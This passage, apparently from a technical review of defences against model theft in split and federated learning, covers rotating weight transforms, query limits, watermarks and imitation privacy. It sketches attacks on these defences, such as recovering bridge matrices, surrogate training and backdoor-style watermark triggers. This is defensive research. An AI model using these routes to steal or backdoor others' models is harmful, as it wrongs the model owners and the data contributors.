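The product stays the same because V·T·T⁻¹·U = V·U. The participants then delete T and repeat the process later with a new matrix.

For an example with two numbers, let V start as the identity matrix and U as (2, −1), so the output is 2·a1 − a2. The first transform is T1 = (0 1 / −1 0), where the slash separates the rows. The second, T2 = (0 1 / 1 0), swaps the two numbers. For a = (1, 1), this gives:

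| Weights | V | U | Message sent | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | (1 0 / 0 1) | (2, −1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| After T1 | (0 1 / −1 0) | (1, 2) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| After T1 and T2 | (1 0 / 0 −1) | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Stolen: V from the start, U from the end | (1 0 / 0 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 |

To repair the stolen pair, the thief needs the product T1·T2, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. A participant who joined just before the end would know T2 but not T1. If only one transform separated the two thefts, the thief would know the whole bridge, so newcomers must wait two rounds before they receive a part of the network. In Llama 3.2 1B, one of the language models tested, a bridge matrix has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million entries.

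The design works best for transformers, the usual architecture of language models. Their skip connections carry values past some of the layers, which ties every part to the transforms on both sides. A thief therefore needs all the parts from within three consecutive rounds. The probability of getting them is roughly

(T − 2)·(3pR)^S,

where T here is the number of rounds, p the thief's share of all the computers, R the number of copies of each part and S the number of parts. Suppose a network has ten parts, with ten copies of each, and the thief controls 0.1% of the computers. After a million rounds, which take almost a year at 30 seconds each, the probability is below one in a billion. Without the transforms, the thief would almost certainly have everything by then. But the protection weakens quickly as the thief's share grows. At 0.67%, the same formula gives about 10%.

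The transforms add very little overhead. During inference on Llama 3.2 1B, applying one every 30 seconds increased latency by about 3%, network traffic by 0.1% and GPU memory use by 10%. During training, applying one every 100 steps increased the time by 1.6% and memory use by less than 1%. Three sizes of GPT-2 reached practically the same final loss with transforms as without them.

These results depend on some technical choices. The matrices should only rotate or reflect the values, because matrices that also stretched them clearly harmed training. The tests used the Muon optimiser because the method doesn't work with the popular optimiser Adam, which stores averages of squared gradients, and squaring removes the signs. With 16-bit numbers, rounding errors ruined the model over 10,000 transforms unless the computer kept a more precise copy of the weights. All the experiments ran on single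 machines, not on a real network of strangers.

Long and colleagues consider two ways to get around the transforms. The more direct one is to calculate the bridge matrix. If the thief sees the same input pass through the boundary at both times, and X and X′ are the observed values, then

X′ = X·(bridge matrix).

With enough varied inputs, the thief can solve this equation. Long and colleagues think this is impractical because the same inputs rarely recur and other participants could notice someone sending artificial ones.

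However, the inputs may not have to be the same. If the bridge is a rotation and the two sets of inputs come from the same population, the bridge also rotates the directions in which the values vary most. A thief could estimate these directions at both times and match them in order of how much the values vary along each. This doesn't determine the sign of each direction, but the thief could work out many of the signs from the averages. It would take an experiment to find out whether these estimates are accurate enough with 2,048 dimensions.

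The other attack, fine-tuning the mismatched parts, took at least 60% of from-scratch training to reach a perplexity of 20 (lower is better) and about 80% to reach 17. A thief might do better by keeping the stolen weights fixed and learning only the bridge matrices, which have far fewer entries than the model has weights. The 60% figure is therefore not a lower limit for all attacks.

None of this prevents training on outputs, because the transforms leave them unchanged. The method also wouldn't protect the hospital and the institute from each other. They would be neighbours at the cut layer, and neighbours have to share T, so the institute could undo it.

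### Fewer and coarser answers

Zhao and colleagues list monitoring queries, altering answers and restricting access as defences against copying a model from its outputs. All three are harder to apply to a partner than to an anonymous customer, because the partner has a good reason to query the model.

The client in the *VTarbel* experiments needed class names for only about 1,000 cases, a tenth of its test set. A query limit strict enough to prevent this would also deny honest clients most of their predictions. If the hospital discharged 10,000 patients a year, it would collect 1,000 class names in about five weeks of normal work.

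A detector can look for strange inputs, but a client that records the joint model's answers for its real patients doesn't send any. Such a client would also pass the random audits that Huang and colleagues proposed. Detection is more promising during training, when an attacker without data has to send artificial images, as in the *EMGAN* tests.

It may be more useful to limit who receives the predictions. In the usual procedure, as Fenaux and colleagues describe it, the server sends every prediction back to the clients. A bank checking a payment for fraud needs the prediction, but the other clients that contributed features may not. If only the bank receives it, the others can't use it to train a surrogate, and the joint model loses no accuracy. The bank could still train a surrogate, and it may have the strongest motive to stop paying its partners.

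### Marking the model

Watermarks are hidden patterns that let an owner recognise a stolen model. Researchers have recently adapted them to divided networks, where several parties may each own a part.

The owner can check a suspect model for the pattern that Dai and colleagues train into the embeddings by running inputs through the model, multiplying its embeddings by a secret matrix and converting the results into bits. A model with the pattern reproduces a chosen bit sequence, while an unrelated one should match about half of the bits by chance. The owner needs access to the suspect model's embeddings, which a thief who sells only predictions is unlikely to grant.

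*Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (2025) lets a client check a suspect model for a watermark using only the model's answers. During training, the client adds a small trigger pattern to some of its inputs and labels them with a class of its choice. Later, it mixes triggered inputs with normal ones and counts how often the suspect model returns that class. The watermark spreads to both the bottom and the top model, so the client can also recognise a model that a thief has made by combining the two.

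However, this trigger is a backdoor. Anyone who discovers it can make the joint model give a wrong answer, and with ten clients there could be ten such triggers. The hospital also couldn't plant one in the usual way, because the institute supplies the labels in vertical federated learning.

*Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (2026) describes a chain of trainers who each train some of the layers and place a mark in their own weights. A verifier tests whether the model is accurate enough, then checks the marks in sequence, using each trainer's identity and a secret number to locate them. This can show who trained which part and expose someone who passes off another trainer's weights as their own.

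A watermark in the weights or embeddings helps most against a thief who takes the original part of the model. It helps least against surrogate training, which is the hardest kind of copying to prevent. Nothing makes a surrogate that starts from random weights place the same bits in the same positions, and it probably won't respond to a secret trigger if it has learned only from ordinary cases.

### Measuring how easily a party can be imitated

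Differential privacy gives data owners a number that limits what others can learn about one person. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Privacy*, tried to define a similar number for model owners. If f is the owner's model and f̂ the imitator's, they take

ρ = average of L(f̂(x), f(x)) over new inputs x and over possible tasks.

L measures disagreement. For a single classification task, L can be 1 when the answers differ and 0 when they agree, so ρ is one minus the fidelity. When ρ is 0, the imitation is perfect and the owner has no protection left.

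Averaging over tasks matters when an organisation offers a general service. In one scenario, called assisted learning, Alice sends Bob a list of target values for cases they share. Bob fits a model to them using his private features and returns the fitted values or the remaining errors. Alice might want to copy Bob's ability to help with any target, including ones she hasn't sent yet.

Suppose Bob uses linear regression with 20 features on 1,000 patients. Each answer reveals one of the patterns his features can produce, and after 20 random lists, Alice almost certainly knows them all. She can then calculate Bob's answer to any further list for these patients without asking him. She never sees his features, and would need more information to copy his service for new patients.

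Xian and colleagues also show that protecting the data doesn't necessarily protect the model. Suppose Bob adds random noise to a feature before releasing it, and both the feature and the noise have a variance of 1. If the true weight is 2, an ordinary regression on the noisy feature gives about 1. Alice knows how strong the noise is, so she can correct for it and recover the 2. The noise may give each patient differential privacy, but with enough patients it gives the model almost none. (Their formula subtracts the noise variance only once from a sum over n patients, instead of n times, but the conclusion holds with the correct factor.)

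Conversely, if Bob publishes one exact feature, no level of differential privacy holds. The model may still be hard to imitate, because Alice lacks the other features.

The definition separates the two goals well, but it is hard to use as a guarantee. It measures one imitator with one set of information, so a high ρ may only mean that nobody has tried the right attack. Xian and colleagues extend it to the best attack in a given class, but someone has to choose the class. VENOM's success against Model Rake shows how much the result can depend on that choice.

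If an attacker lacks some modalities and can reach at most 75% fidelity on new cases with its own data, then ρ is at least 0.25 for that task, whatever surrogate the attacker trains. However, calculating this limit requires knowing the joint model and how the modalities are related.

### The defences compared

| Defence | Target it protects | Cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted messages (S-1) | Bottom models | Low for encryption alone, high for calculating on the result | Clients can often recover their gradients |
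| Only the finished part readable (S-2) | Top model, other parties' bottom models | Training under encryption or in trusted hardware | Model completion; the top model as a teacher |
| No part readable (S-3) | All parts | Protected calculation for every new case; 157 days in one test | Surrogates trained on predictions |
| Public and private top model | Private embeddings | 8.6 seconds in the same test, 10.21% lower accuracy | Public embeddings remain readable |
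| Changing transforms | Weights collected over time | 3% delay at inference, 1.6% more training time | Training on outputs; neighbours know the transform |
| Predictions for one party only | Joint function | No loss of accuracy | That party can still copy |
| Query limits and detection | Joint function | Honest clients may lose answers | A thief can use ordinary cases |
| Watermarks | None directly; evidence after a theft | Access to the suspect model, or a backdoor | New surrogates may lack the mark |
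| Model Rake | Bottom model | Almost no accuracy on tables, apparently 12 points or more on MNIST | VENOM |
| L1 penalty | Top model | 1.3 to 6.7 points of accuracy with five server layers | The mildest penalty leaves a copy with 87% accuracy |
| DIMIP | Label information in a client's bottom model | Under 2 points on CIFAR-10 | Earlier layers may keep useful features |
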